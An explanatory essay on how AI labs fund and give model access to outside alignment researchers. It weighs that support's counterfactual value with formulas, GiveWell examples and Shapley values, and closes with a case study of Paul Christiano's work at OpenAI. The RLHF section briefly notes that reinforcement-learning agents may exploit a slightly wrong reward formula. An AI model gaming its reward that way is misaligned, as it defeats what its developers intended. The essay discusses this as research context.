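# AI Labs' Support for Outside Safety Researchers and Whether It Adds to Alignment Work

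## What support do AI labs give to outside safety researchers, and why is its value disputed?

AI labs are companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs employ their own safety researchers, and several also support people outside their ordinary staff who set their own safety agenda. These labs give them money, computing power, access to models, advice and sometimes a job.

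Much of this support goes to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says alignment also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI systems under human oversight. It warns that methods that work for today's models may not work for more capable ones.

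It is hard to tell how much alignment research exists because of this support. A lab's payment adds little if the researcher would have done the same work with other funding, however good the work is, but it adds the whole project if she would otherwise have dropped it. The support's counterfactual value is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the support. People who follow the field have disagreed about this value since at least 2020.

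### Forms of support

Grants are the simplest form of support. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025. This is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have also joined, alongside public bodies and charities. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and may also get computing resources and expert advice. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60.

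OpenAI says that its money let the fund support more of the projects it had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. If so, OpenAI cannot take credit for the fund's best projects, which would have been funded anyway. Its money added only the lowest-ranked projects that received funding, which would be five projects at the top of the price range or many more at the lower end.

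API credits are prepaid use of a lab's models through its programming interface, and the sums are much smaller. Anthropic's scheme, described in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), normally gives successful applicants $1,000, and it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. The credits cover only public models, and the usual rules of use still apply. This is awkward for researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), because Anthropic may act against accounts that break the rules too often. OpenAI runs a similar scheme that gives up to $1,000. The credits amount to a discount, since anyone can buy the same access, and Anthropic suggests that applicants in a hurry do so. They could still make the difference between a student without a budget running an experiment and not running it at all, and OpenAI says that it especially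 wants to help researchers with limited means.

Some labs give outside researchers computing resources to train models as well as prompt them. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers can use them to retrain a model and see what changes, which Anthropic's credits do not allow.

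Model access covers everything a researcher may do with a model, from sending it prompts to retraining it or reading its internal states. Labs have offered early access as a form of support for some time. Anthropic says in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that it let selected safety researchers use its model Claude from 2022, before Claude was on sale. A recent OpenAI arrangement gives much deeper access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from within. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what they may see depends on the evaluation, and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). They can also talk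 to the engineers responsible.

The depth of the access is also disputed. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it picks the employees Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the partners credible, but found that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

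Mentoring usually comes with a stipend. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly payment, computing resources, a mentor from the company and, if they want one, a desk in Berkeley. In return, OpenAI expects a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. Fellows do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they benefit from closeness to the lab mainly through their mentor.

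Finally, a lab can hire a researcher and largely let that person choose which questions to work on. The dispute developed around OpenAI's employment of Paul Christiano, who worked there on alignment in 2020. This kind of support is the hardest to price because, besides a salary, the researcher gets engineers to build experiments, colleagues to argue with, and models that nobody outside the company can use.

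### Degrees of "outside"

These arrangements differ greatly in how closely they tie researchers to the lab. Researchers who use credits are tied to it only by an account. They keep their employer and their research question, though Anthropic gives credits only for topics it considers high priority. Grantees depend on the money for longer, since it may pay for staff and time, but in The Alignment Project a government body acts as an intermediary between them and the companies that contribute.

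A fellow has closer ties to the lab, which pays her living costs for some months and has an employee guide her work. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, as Anthropic describes it, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The research questions are meant to fit Anthropic's priorities, so a fellow there has less freedom than the term "independent researcher" suggests.

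Contractors and paid visitors work for the lab, or inside it, for a fixed term. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, lists an Anthropic Residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Staff of an outside organisation may also work on site while remaining its employees. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that members of its team will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its internal alignment tests. They will see things that an OpenAI fellow, who takes OpenAI's stipend, will not. Researchers who depend more on a lab therefore do not always have more access to its systems.

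Employees are the researchers closest to a lab. Most safety employees work on what the company needs, and nobody would call them outside researchers. Christiano is a borderline case because he had a research agenda largely of his own, but OpenAI paid his salary and could in principle have changed his duties or ended his job. Any total for lab support depends a good deal on whether it includes him. An estimate that covers only grants and credits leaves out the kind of support that people have praised most.

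### The exchange of August 2020

The praise came up on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. In August 2020, a few months after OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, a user asked whether the company's work would unintentionally increase existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

Ben Pace, who helped to run the forum, was mostly critical in his answer. He saw an obvious reason to expect OpenAI to do more harm than good, because it seemed to be trying to reach human-level AI as fast as possible. But he was grateful for the safety work it did and supported. It gave people like Christiano and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, a lot of support and engineers, and Pace thought this was better than what they would probably have got elsewhere. He added that his overall opinion of OpenAI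 could easily change.

The opposing argument appeared in the same thread, though not as a direct answer to Pace. A user named Vaniver had described two hypothetical scientists, Dr Light and Dr Wily. More money lets Light do research that makes the world safer, but lets Wily do research that makes it more dangerous. Vaniver pointed out that a company may achieve nothing by refusing Wily its computers, since he might find as many or more elsewhere.

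David Manheim, a policy researcher, applied the same reasoning to Light. If OpenAI hires Light instead of Wily, Light does safety research there, but he would have done it anyway, perhaps with slightly less funding. Wily takes his work on making AI more capable to another employer, who may give him more resources. On this view, the hire adds little safety research overall and mainly changes where each scientist works.

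Manheim did not mention Christiano or Olah, but if his argument applies to them, OpenAI's support was worth much less than Pace supposed. Pace did not claim that Christiano would have stopped working on alignment without OpenAI, though, and Manheim allowed that Light might have had less money, so both could be right about the same person. They differ on how much a lab's support adds to a researcher's resources, and on how much the addition is worth in research.

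That probably varies with the kind of research. Someone who proves theorems can carry on with a modest income and would not gain much from a team of engineers, but someone who wants to train a large model in a new way cannot start without engineers and computers. OpenAI has since drawn much the same distinction. It says that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing, but concedes that labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of useful inquiry. The concession is more credible because OpenAI has every reason to stress what only labs can do.

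Neither Pace nor Manheim offered evidence. Pace did not say what other offers Christiano or Olah had, who else might have paid for engineers, or which research would have failed without them. Manheim's researcher was fictional, and he gave no example of a real one who had lost a lab's support and kept working. It would be unfair to expect much more from forum comments, and Vaniver had given one reason why better information was scarce, which is that the people who know most about OpenAI are closest to it and have reason to be careful about what they say.

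### What one would need to know

Judging who was right requires a clear idea of the alternative world used for comparison, and Pace and Manheim did not describe theirs in any detail. At least five other matters also affect the answer.

One reason the value of lab support is disputed is that other funders exist. A researcher who wants freedom and a salary now has options besides working at a lab. MATS, a non-profit that trains alignment researchers, runs a residency for people with their own long-term agendas. cleverhack reports that the residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six to 24 months, with no preset cap on computing, and takes up to 30 people a year. Governments are giving larger sums. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports C$300 million for a single non-profit, LawZero, which is also one of The Alignment Project's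 60 grantees. This money makes a lab's grant easier to replace, but another funder might not have picked the same people, and The Alignment Project still turned down more than nine in ten applicants.

Access differs from funding because no charity, however much money it had, could provide OpenAI's unreleased models or training data. If Christiano's or Olah's work depended on that kind of access, donors' willingness to fund them would be weak evidence of what they would have achieved elsewhere. Manheim's case is stronger if their work did not depend on it.

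Lab support also affects researchers' careers. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it argued that mentoring and money would expand the pool of safety researchers. More than 200 people have since taken part, and Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on safety. That figure is equally consistent with a growing field and with a lab recruiting people who would have done safety research elsewhere. According to a LessWrong post cited by cleverhack, the programme accepts only about 1.6% of applicants, so many of those it takes probably had other good options.

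Independence matters because support can change what researchers choose to study or are willing to say. People who worry about this often suspect the lab's motives. *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (The Next Web, 2026) noted that OpenAI publicised its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two teams concerned with long-term safety. The timing shows little by itself, since a company could hardly set up a six-figure or larger programme with an outside partner within hours, and a fellowship run for the sake of a lab's reputation still pays for research. Safety research would suffer if fellows avoided subjects that embarrass the lab, or if the company used outside work as a substitute for its own.

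The value of OpenAI's support also depends on whether the research was worth doing. Christiano is best known for helping develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. RLHF makes models behave better but also makes them more useful as products, so some critics think it contributed to the race that alignment research should slow down. One defence is that work which advances AI does little harm if others would soon have done the same. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* attributes a version of this argument to Christiano and disputes it, arguing that the harms of such work are much greater than they may appear. The defence also weakens the case for crediting OpenAI's support, because if RLHF would have arrived at about the same time without Christiano, speeding it up did little good as well as little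 harm.

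## Compared with what?

Any claim about how much a lab's support added compares what happened with what would have happened if the support had been different. That alternative is the baseline, and the claim can't be assessed until someone specifies it. People who agree on everything a safety programme produced can still disagree about whether it added a great deal or almost nothing if they use different baselines.

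### Four baselines

In a 2020 discussion of OpenAI, the LessWrong user Vaniver described four scenarios to compare an organisation with: its staff vanish, it closes and its staff find work elsewhere, another organisation absorbs it, or it has slightly more or less money.

The answer can vary widely with the comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's safety researchers produce work worth 100 units a year. If they vanished, the world would lose all 100. If the lab closed and they produced 70 units in other jobs, the loss would be 30. If a company bought the lab, it might keep the team together and get 90 units out of it, so the loss would be 10. If the lab's safety budget fell by 1%, it would probably drop its least promising experiment, and the loss would be perhaps 0.4.

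The vanishing baseline is the easiest to use because it only requires a list of what the researchers did. Anyone who judges a lab by its list of safety papers is using it, probably without meaning to. But it measures the value of the researchers rather than of the lab, since they would still exist whatever the lab decided. Closure is a better baseline for judging whether the lab's existence is good, though that also depends on the staff who make AI more capable and where they would go. Absorption is relevant when a takeover is a real prospect. It may mainly change who sets a team's priorities, leaving its budget and membership largely the same.

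A lab deciding on next year's grants needs to compare its budget with a slightly larger or smaller one, and average cost-effectiveness can mislead it. GiveWell (2021), which evaluates charities, illustrates this with an imaginary distribution of malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who arrives after the first million pays $8,000 per life. OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project resembles the later donation, since it paid for the projects at the bottom of the funded list. Research is harder to divide than net distribution, though. Half a training run may be worth nothing, so a small cut could end a whole project.

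Vaniver also separated three effects an employer has on a researcher: it supplies resources, influences the direction of her work, and surrounds her with colleagues. A small change in the budget affects mostly resources, while a move to another employer may change all three. The influence of colleagues is the easiest to overlook because she also influences them. A safety researcher who persuades the engineers around her to test a model more carefully has done valuable work that doesn't appear in her papers. At a university, she might have written the same papers without persuading those engineers.

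### Missing, late or worse

A lab's support can make research happen, make it happen sooner or make it better. If only the first counted, a good deal of famous science would have no counterfactual value. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time, so the world would still have had it if only one of them had worked on it.

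The value of getting a result earlier depends on what people do with it. Suppose a method for checking AI models would be useful for ten years, until newer systems make it obsolete. If it arrives two years late, it loses a fifth of its value. If the late version is also only three quarters as good, 60% of the original value remains (0.8 × 0.75).

This calculation assumes that the method is equally useful in every year. If developers need it before they train a particular system, a two-month delay could make it useless. If no lab would adopt it for five years anyway, a two-year delay makes no difference. Two people can therefore agree that a lab brought research forward by two years and still disagree about whether that was important.

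### A formula for counterfactual value

These distinctions fit into one formula:

D = Q[1 − (a·f + (1 − a)·g)] + a·m − c

- D is the counterfactual value of the lab's support.
- Q is the value of the work that the lab supported.
- a is the chance that another funder or employer would have replaced the support.
- f is the fraction of Q that the researcher would have produced with the replacement, and g is the fraction she would have produced without one. Both allow for delay and lower quality.
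- m is the value of what the other funder does with the freed money, which it can spend elsewhere because the lab paid first.
- c is what the lab's resources would otherwise have achieved.

The expression a·f + (1 − a)·g is the share of the work expected to exist without the lab. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share the lab added.

In an invented example, let Q be 10, a 0.8, f 0.7, g 0.3, m 2 and c 0.5. The expected share of the work without the lab is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the lab added the other 38%, or 3.8 units. The freed money adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and we subtract 0.5 for the other use of the lab's resources. D is therefore 4.9, about half the value of the work.

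That figure is an average over two possibilities. D is 4.5 if another funder would have stepped in and 6.5 if not. Someone who later learned what the other funder had planned would replace 4.9 with one of those values.

The table varies a and f and keeps the other inputs as they were.

| Fraction produced with a replacement (f) | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
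| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

In the bottom row, another funder could replace the lab perfectly, so D falls quickly as replacement becomes more likely. In the top row, D rises because the replacement would not have helped the researcher at all, perhaps because she needed a model that money could not buy, and the other funder does more good by spending its money elsewhere. A high chance of replacement lowers the value of a lab's support only if Q(f − g), which is what the replacement would have added to the researcher's work, is greater than m. Evidence that other funders were willing to pay is therefore not enough to show that the lab's support was less valuable.

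Manheim's Dr Light would have done his safety research anyway, so his case has a high g. With g at 0.9, f at 0.95 and the other inputs as in the first example, D is 1.7. Nearly all of that comes from the freed money, and the lab's effect on Light's own research is only 0.6.

The last two terms can matter more than the research itself. If another funder would certainly have replaced the lab without any loss, the formula reduces to m − c, the value of what the other funder does with its freed money minus the value of what the lab would have done with its own. Abraham Rowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less …*, makes a similar point about people who try to influence how others give. D is higher if the lab would otherwise have spent the money on marketing than if it would have spent it on its own alignment team. If the lab would have spent it on making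 models more capable, and one considers that harmful, c is negative and D rises.

GiveWell makes estimates of this kind for real grants, including grants to a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine (*The fungibility question*, 2024). It estimated a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if GiveWell did not. It thought one of those funders, the Global Fund, would otherwise use its money about 14% as well. If the replacement is perfect and nothing happens without it (f = 1 and g = 0), the formula leaves about 83% of the programme's value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell's full estimates were further apart, at around 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, and it said replacement was an important reason for the gap.

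When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses", although the researchers had spoken to officials, other funders and experts. An estimate for a lab's support to a single researcher would probably rest on weaker guesses, since there are fewer comparable grants to learn from.

The formula also assumes that the lab's payment frees other people's money. Sometimes it attracts money instead, as when a charity joins a project only because a lab has offered the computing. The charity then gives up whatever else it would have done with that money. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) works through an imaginary case in which a charity spends $5,000 on distributing pills and causes a government to spend another $5,000. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so GiveWell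 credits the charity with 750. A lab that attracts money from other safety funders should make the same deduction.

### Why the values do not add up

Counterfactual values work well for one contributor at a time, but adding them together is a mistake. Suppose a researcher produces 3 units alone, 7 with a grant from a philanthropic funder, 10 with a lab's support, and 11 with both. Neither the funder nor the lab produces anything without her.

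If she drops out, the world loses 11 units. If the lab drops out, the world loses 4, because she and the funder still produce 7. If the funder drops out, the world loses 1. These losses add up to 16, more than the 11 units the three produced together, because some of the research needs both the researcher and the lab and is counted in full for each.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a 2026 blog post on the ethics of shared credit, describes a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for them were all necessary for the victory, so all three can each claim full credit for it. All three claims are true because each is about what would have happened if that one person had acted differently.

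The total can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual value of zero for calculus, ignoring any delay. Sempere also considers a case in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. The British government's aid department would otherwise have contributed $500,000, but instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual value is then $750,000 and the department's is $250,000, but together they do $1.25 million worth of good. A lab and a charity that are both willing to fund the same researcher are in much the same position.

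Funders who forget this can easily claim credit for one another's achievements. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more "leverage" a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor. OpenAI could say that its money helped bring about The Alignment Project, and the British government could say that its commitment brought in OpenAI. Both might be partly right, but adding their claims together would count some of the same impact twice.

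### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised a way to divide a joint result so that the parts do add up. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, explain it by imagining that the contributors join one at a time, in random order. Each contributor's Shapley value is the average of what they add when they join, taken over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

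Here n is the number of contributors, v(S) is what a group S would produce by itself, and the sum covers every group without contributor i. The bracket is what i adds to the group. The factorials count the orders in which exactly that group joins before i.

With three contributors there are six orders, so the case of the researcher, the funder and the lab fits in a short table.

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Funder adds | Lab adds |
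|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, funder, lab | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Researcher, lab, funder | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Funder, researcher, lab | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Funder, lab, researcher | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab, researcher, funder | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Lab, funder, researcher | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The averages add up to 11. The lab's share is 2.5, lower than its counterfactual value of 4, because the averages include orders in which the lab joins before the researcher and has nobody to support.

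Shapley showed that only his rule has a certain set of properties, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency (the shares add up to the total), symmetry (relabelling the contributors does not change what each one gets) and linearity (a contributor's share in two combined games is the sum of their shares in each).

Sempere argues that altruists should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual value. In an example he takes from another writer, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual value of 15 if they fund the large project, since it needs both donations, but only 10 if they fund the small ones. If both maximise counterfactual value, they will therefore do 15 units of good when they could have done 20. Their Shapley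 values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so maximising Shapley value leads them to the better choice.

David Manheim, whose doubts about hiring Dr Light rested on counterfactual reasoning, later agreed with Sempere. His *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* describes three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. One team's attempt matters only if it succeeds and the other two fail, a 12.5% chance. The three figures add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If each team's backers judged their investment by the 12.5%, they might all decline to fund work that was clearly worth paying for. Safety funders could make the same mistake if each assumed that another would pay.

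### Replies to Sempere

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Sempere's method gives bad advice once the others have made up their minds. Sempere quotes the objection in *Shapley Values II* (2020). Suppose that Bob has already given his $1,000 to the large project. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a small project and produce 10. If she simply applied Shapley values, she would still choose the small one, and the world would be worse off. Ord suggested treating commitments that others have made as fixed and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open.

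Sempere answered that this would reward people for committing early. If Bob knows that Alice will complete whatever he starts, he can steer her money to his favourite charity by paying first. Sempere has a point when funders deal with each other repeatedly, as safety funders do. But if Alice's choice about her $1,000 will not affect what Bob does later, Ord's advice produces more good.

Ord had drawn on *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, in which the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected the view that people who act together should each count an equal share of the result. In one of his cases, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty lives alone elsewhere. Her equal share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so on that view she would leave, and fifty more people would die. Sempere points out that Shapley values take her other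 option into account. Her Shapley value is 62.5 if she joins and 50 if she leaves, so she should join. Shapley values treat everyone's decision as still open, so they answer Parfit's case but not Ord's.

One of Manheim's readers disputed the vaccine example too, arguing that the 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they are still deciding, the three teams could talk to each other, since they share a goal. The reader also showed that Shapley values can lead to too much effort. If success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2, one or two attempts produce a net gain of 2, while three produce a net gain of 1. Each team's Shapley value is still positive, at one third of a unit, so all three might go ahead. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive value only shows that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with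 their other options.

Shapley values are also hard to use in practice, because calculating them requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would produce. Anyone who knew that could pick the best arrangement directly, without the Shapley values.

The result also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose the lab in the example consists of an engineering team and a computing team, and the researcher needs both. Counting the teams separately raises their combined share from 2.5 to about 3.2, even though the research is the same. Sempere acknowledges this problem, and also that the method does not account for effort, so someone who only makes an indispensable phone call can get as much credit as someone who pays half the costs. Similarly, a lab that opens a model to a researcher at almost no expense could receive a large share.

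A reader of the 2026 blog post observed that sharing credit and making decisions are different tasks. Sempere had come close to this in 2020, when he separated choosing what to do together from rewarding people and dividing the gains, and warned that Shapley values were imperfect for social purposes such as awards and punishments. OpenAI, UK AISI and a researcher can use Shapley values, or another rule they all accept, to divide the credit for a result without counting any of it twice. To decide whether to renew its contribution, OpenAI needs the counterfactual value, which requires an honest guess about what the others would do. How much alignment research exists because of lab support is also a counterfactual question, so the quantity to estimate is D. For all the labs together, D has to be estimated against a baseline in which none of them gives support, because adding up each lab's separate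 D could count the same research twice or miss some of it.

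## What did OpenAI's support change in Paul Christiano's research?

Paul Christiano was one of the two researchers Ben Pace named when he praised OpenAI's support in 2020. Christiano's career offers better evidence than the forum thread because he worked on alignment before, during and after his time at the company. According to *AI alignment*, a page on his website, he was on OpenAI's safety team from January 2017 to January 2021 and began running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, in March 2021. He has also explained publicly why he stayed at OpenAI and why he left. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the company, but his work elsewhere gives some idea.

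His projects needed very different things, so a lab could add more to some of them than to others.

| Work | When | What it mainly needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early proposals for AI systems guided by human approval | Before 2017 | Time |
| Training agents on human preferences | 2017 | Engineers and computing |
| Training language models on human judgements | Up to 2021 | A large language model, engineers and paid raters |
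| Iterated amplification, a plan for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge | Before and during his time at OpenAI | Time |
| ARC's theoretical research | From 2021 | Time and a few colleagues |
| ARC's tests for dangerous capabilities | By 2023 | Access to AI labs' models |

### Before OpenAI

Christiano studied learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, at the University of California, Berkeley. In his *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he said his main mistake as a researcher came between 2012 and 2014, when he dismissed imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy people, and basically gave up on machine learning as a route to aligned AI. He noticed the mistake only when he tried to write down carefully why these approaches were doomed.

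His favourite of his own blog posts, from this early period, proposed "approval-directed agents", AI systems that take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing a goal of their own. He said in 2021 that he had not really understood where the difficulties were when he wrote it, but that it had put his thinking on a much better course. He needed no engineers or special computers for this work.

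Christiano did have some outside money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended $50,000 for his project, which it summarised in *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. Christiano argued that keeping a person in control of every decision would become more limiting and expensive as AI improved. He proposed studying systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if she had been involved. The grant was part of a programme for 37 teams that Elon Musk backed and the institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

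He was also working with people at AI labs while he was still a student. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. He was affiliated with Berkeley, and his co-authors were at Google Brain, Stanford and OpenAI.

OpenAI knew about Paul Christiano's work on AI safety when it took him on. In an early *Team update*, co-founder Greg Brockman welcomed him as a PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety and had won two paper awards for theoretical work. Christiano first came as an intern and had joined full-time by January 2017, when OpenAI's *Team update* gave its total size as 45 people.

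Christiano would therefore have kept working on alignment in almost any realistic alternative, as Manheim assumed of Dr Light. OpenAI could only have changed which research he did, how quickly he did it and how good it was.

### Learning from human preferences

The project that made Christiano well known dealt with a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system, called an agent, by rewarding it for good results. Someone has to write a formula for the reward. This is easy in an arcade game that keeps score, but hard for something like a graceful backflip, and an agent may exploit a formula that is slightly wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people compare examples instead. Their method repeats four steps:

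1. The agent acts in a simulated world, more or less at random to begin with.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people pick.
4. The agent trains to get high scores from the reward model, which produces new clips to compare.

The reward model treats a person's choice as a matter of probability. If it gives clips A and B total scores of R(A) and R(B), it predicts that she will choose A with probability

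P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

For example, if A scores 3 and B scores 2, it predicts that she will pick A about 73% of the time. If people keep picking B in such cases, training changes the scores until the predictions fit their choices better.

The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots without giving the agents access to the true reward, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the backflip took 900 bits of feedback. That is roughly 900 choices between two clips, since each choice supplies at most one bit. According to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), the evaluator needed less than an hour, which works out at about four seconds a choice. The Register also warned that harder tasks, such as writing emails, would need more feedback and could become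 expensive.

OpenAI did this work with DeepMind, which described the paper as part of a continuing collaboration between Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind and Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI (DeepMind, 2017).

Much of the idea also predated the project. Christiano told TIME in 2023 that learning from human feedback had stood out as "a very early and natural step" when he thought about alignment before joining OpenAI. He added that others, especially in robotics, had already worked on learning goals from humans, usually in much simpler settings. In 2017, OpenAI acknowledged the earlier work and claimed only to have scaled the approach up to much more complicated tasks.

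A strong academic group could probably have run an experiment like the paper's without OpenAI, though perhaps later and with less engineering behind it. University researchers also used Atari games and simulated robots, and an hour of a person's time costs very little. Christiano has said of useful alignment algorithms in general that someone would probably have developed them later anyway. On that view, OpenAI's support only made the result arrive earlier.

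The answer also depends on whether the comparison removes only OpenAI's support or every lab's. If only OpenAI had withdrawn, DeepMind's three authors might have continued, possibly with Christiano as a university collaborator or a new colleague there. If no lab had supported safety research, all six authors would have needed other employers or other topics. OpenAI's support could therefore have added fairly little to this paper, while the labs' combined support added much more.

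### From games to GPT-3

The case that OpenAI's support changed Christiano's research is stronger for his later work on language models. He told TIME that his team tried to apply the method to them around the time OpenAI trained GPT-1, or slightly before. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, noted that he eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

Christiano's recruitment post from autumn 2020, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, describes the people and software such a team used. The team had seven members and was looking for one or two more. It had been retraining GPT-3 with a reward model learned from human feedback, and about 70 people supplied judgements and other input for training. In one procedure, the team's software took passages from books, collected several workers' answers to questions about them, ran a language model on the answers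 and showed the results to another person for evaluation. Engineers had to build this system, monitor the workers' speed and quality, and automate the assignment of tasks. They also maintained the code for training large models in new ways, which had to be flexible enough for experiments nobody could predict.

Christiano could not have done this project at a university in 2020. Outsiders could send prompts to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but his team needed to change the model itself. He might have tested the same ideas on a smaller public model, but he would have learned less about whether they worked on the most capable systems of the time. He wrote that working with GPT-3 was one of the team's main advantages, because it was similar enough to the advanced AI he worried about that they could study important alignment problems without relying on speculation. The team also worked on every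 stage from an idea to a working product.

However, OpenAI had a commercial reason to pay for some of this research. Christiano pointed out that the company was already selling access to GPT-3, and that a model that tried to help its user would be worth more to it than one that only predicted the next word of internet text. A product team might therefore have developed a similar technique even if OpenAI had never given Christiano his own team.

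This argument does not apply equally to all of the team's work. The team spent only about 20% of its effort applying basic alignment methods to the API. About 60% went to tasks too hard for people to evaluate unaided, such as summarising more text than the human trainers had time to read. For these, the team had weaker models handle short passages and used their output to help people supervise a stronger model working on a long text. The remaining 20% went to conceptual research on questions that nobody knew how to supervise and to experiments in which people debated each other. OpenAI's customers had little immediate use for most of this work, so it more likely depended on Christiano's freedom to choose his own direction.

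Christiano also said in the post that the team had the money to hire more people, but its bottleneck was finding excellent researchers and engineers. He was trying to attract applicants, so he had an incentive to describe the team's position favourably. If he was right, another $1 million from OpenAI would have added little research in 2020, even though most of the team's work would have stopped without the model, the engineers and the raters.

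### The cost to his theoretical work

Christiano's other main contribution during these years was a plan called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, each working on a smaller part of it. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the answer that the person and the copies reached together. The new assistant should be more capable, so the person can use copies of it to answer harder questions, and the process repeats. The plan is meant to let people keep supervising AI systems even when they could not check the final answers on their own.

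Experiments can test parts of this plan, and the team's work on long texts used a similar principle. But developing the plan and looking for its flaws mainly required time.

Christiano continued his research while working at OpenAI. The March 2017 newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a non-profit known for theoretical work on AI risk, listed a new piece by him on reliability, reward learning, and "deliberation and amplification". MIRI's April newsletter included another of his essays among OpenAI's new work. He also kept his connections outside the company. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) introduces him as an OpenAI employee, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a board member of Ought, another non-profit.

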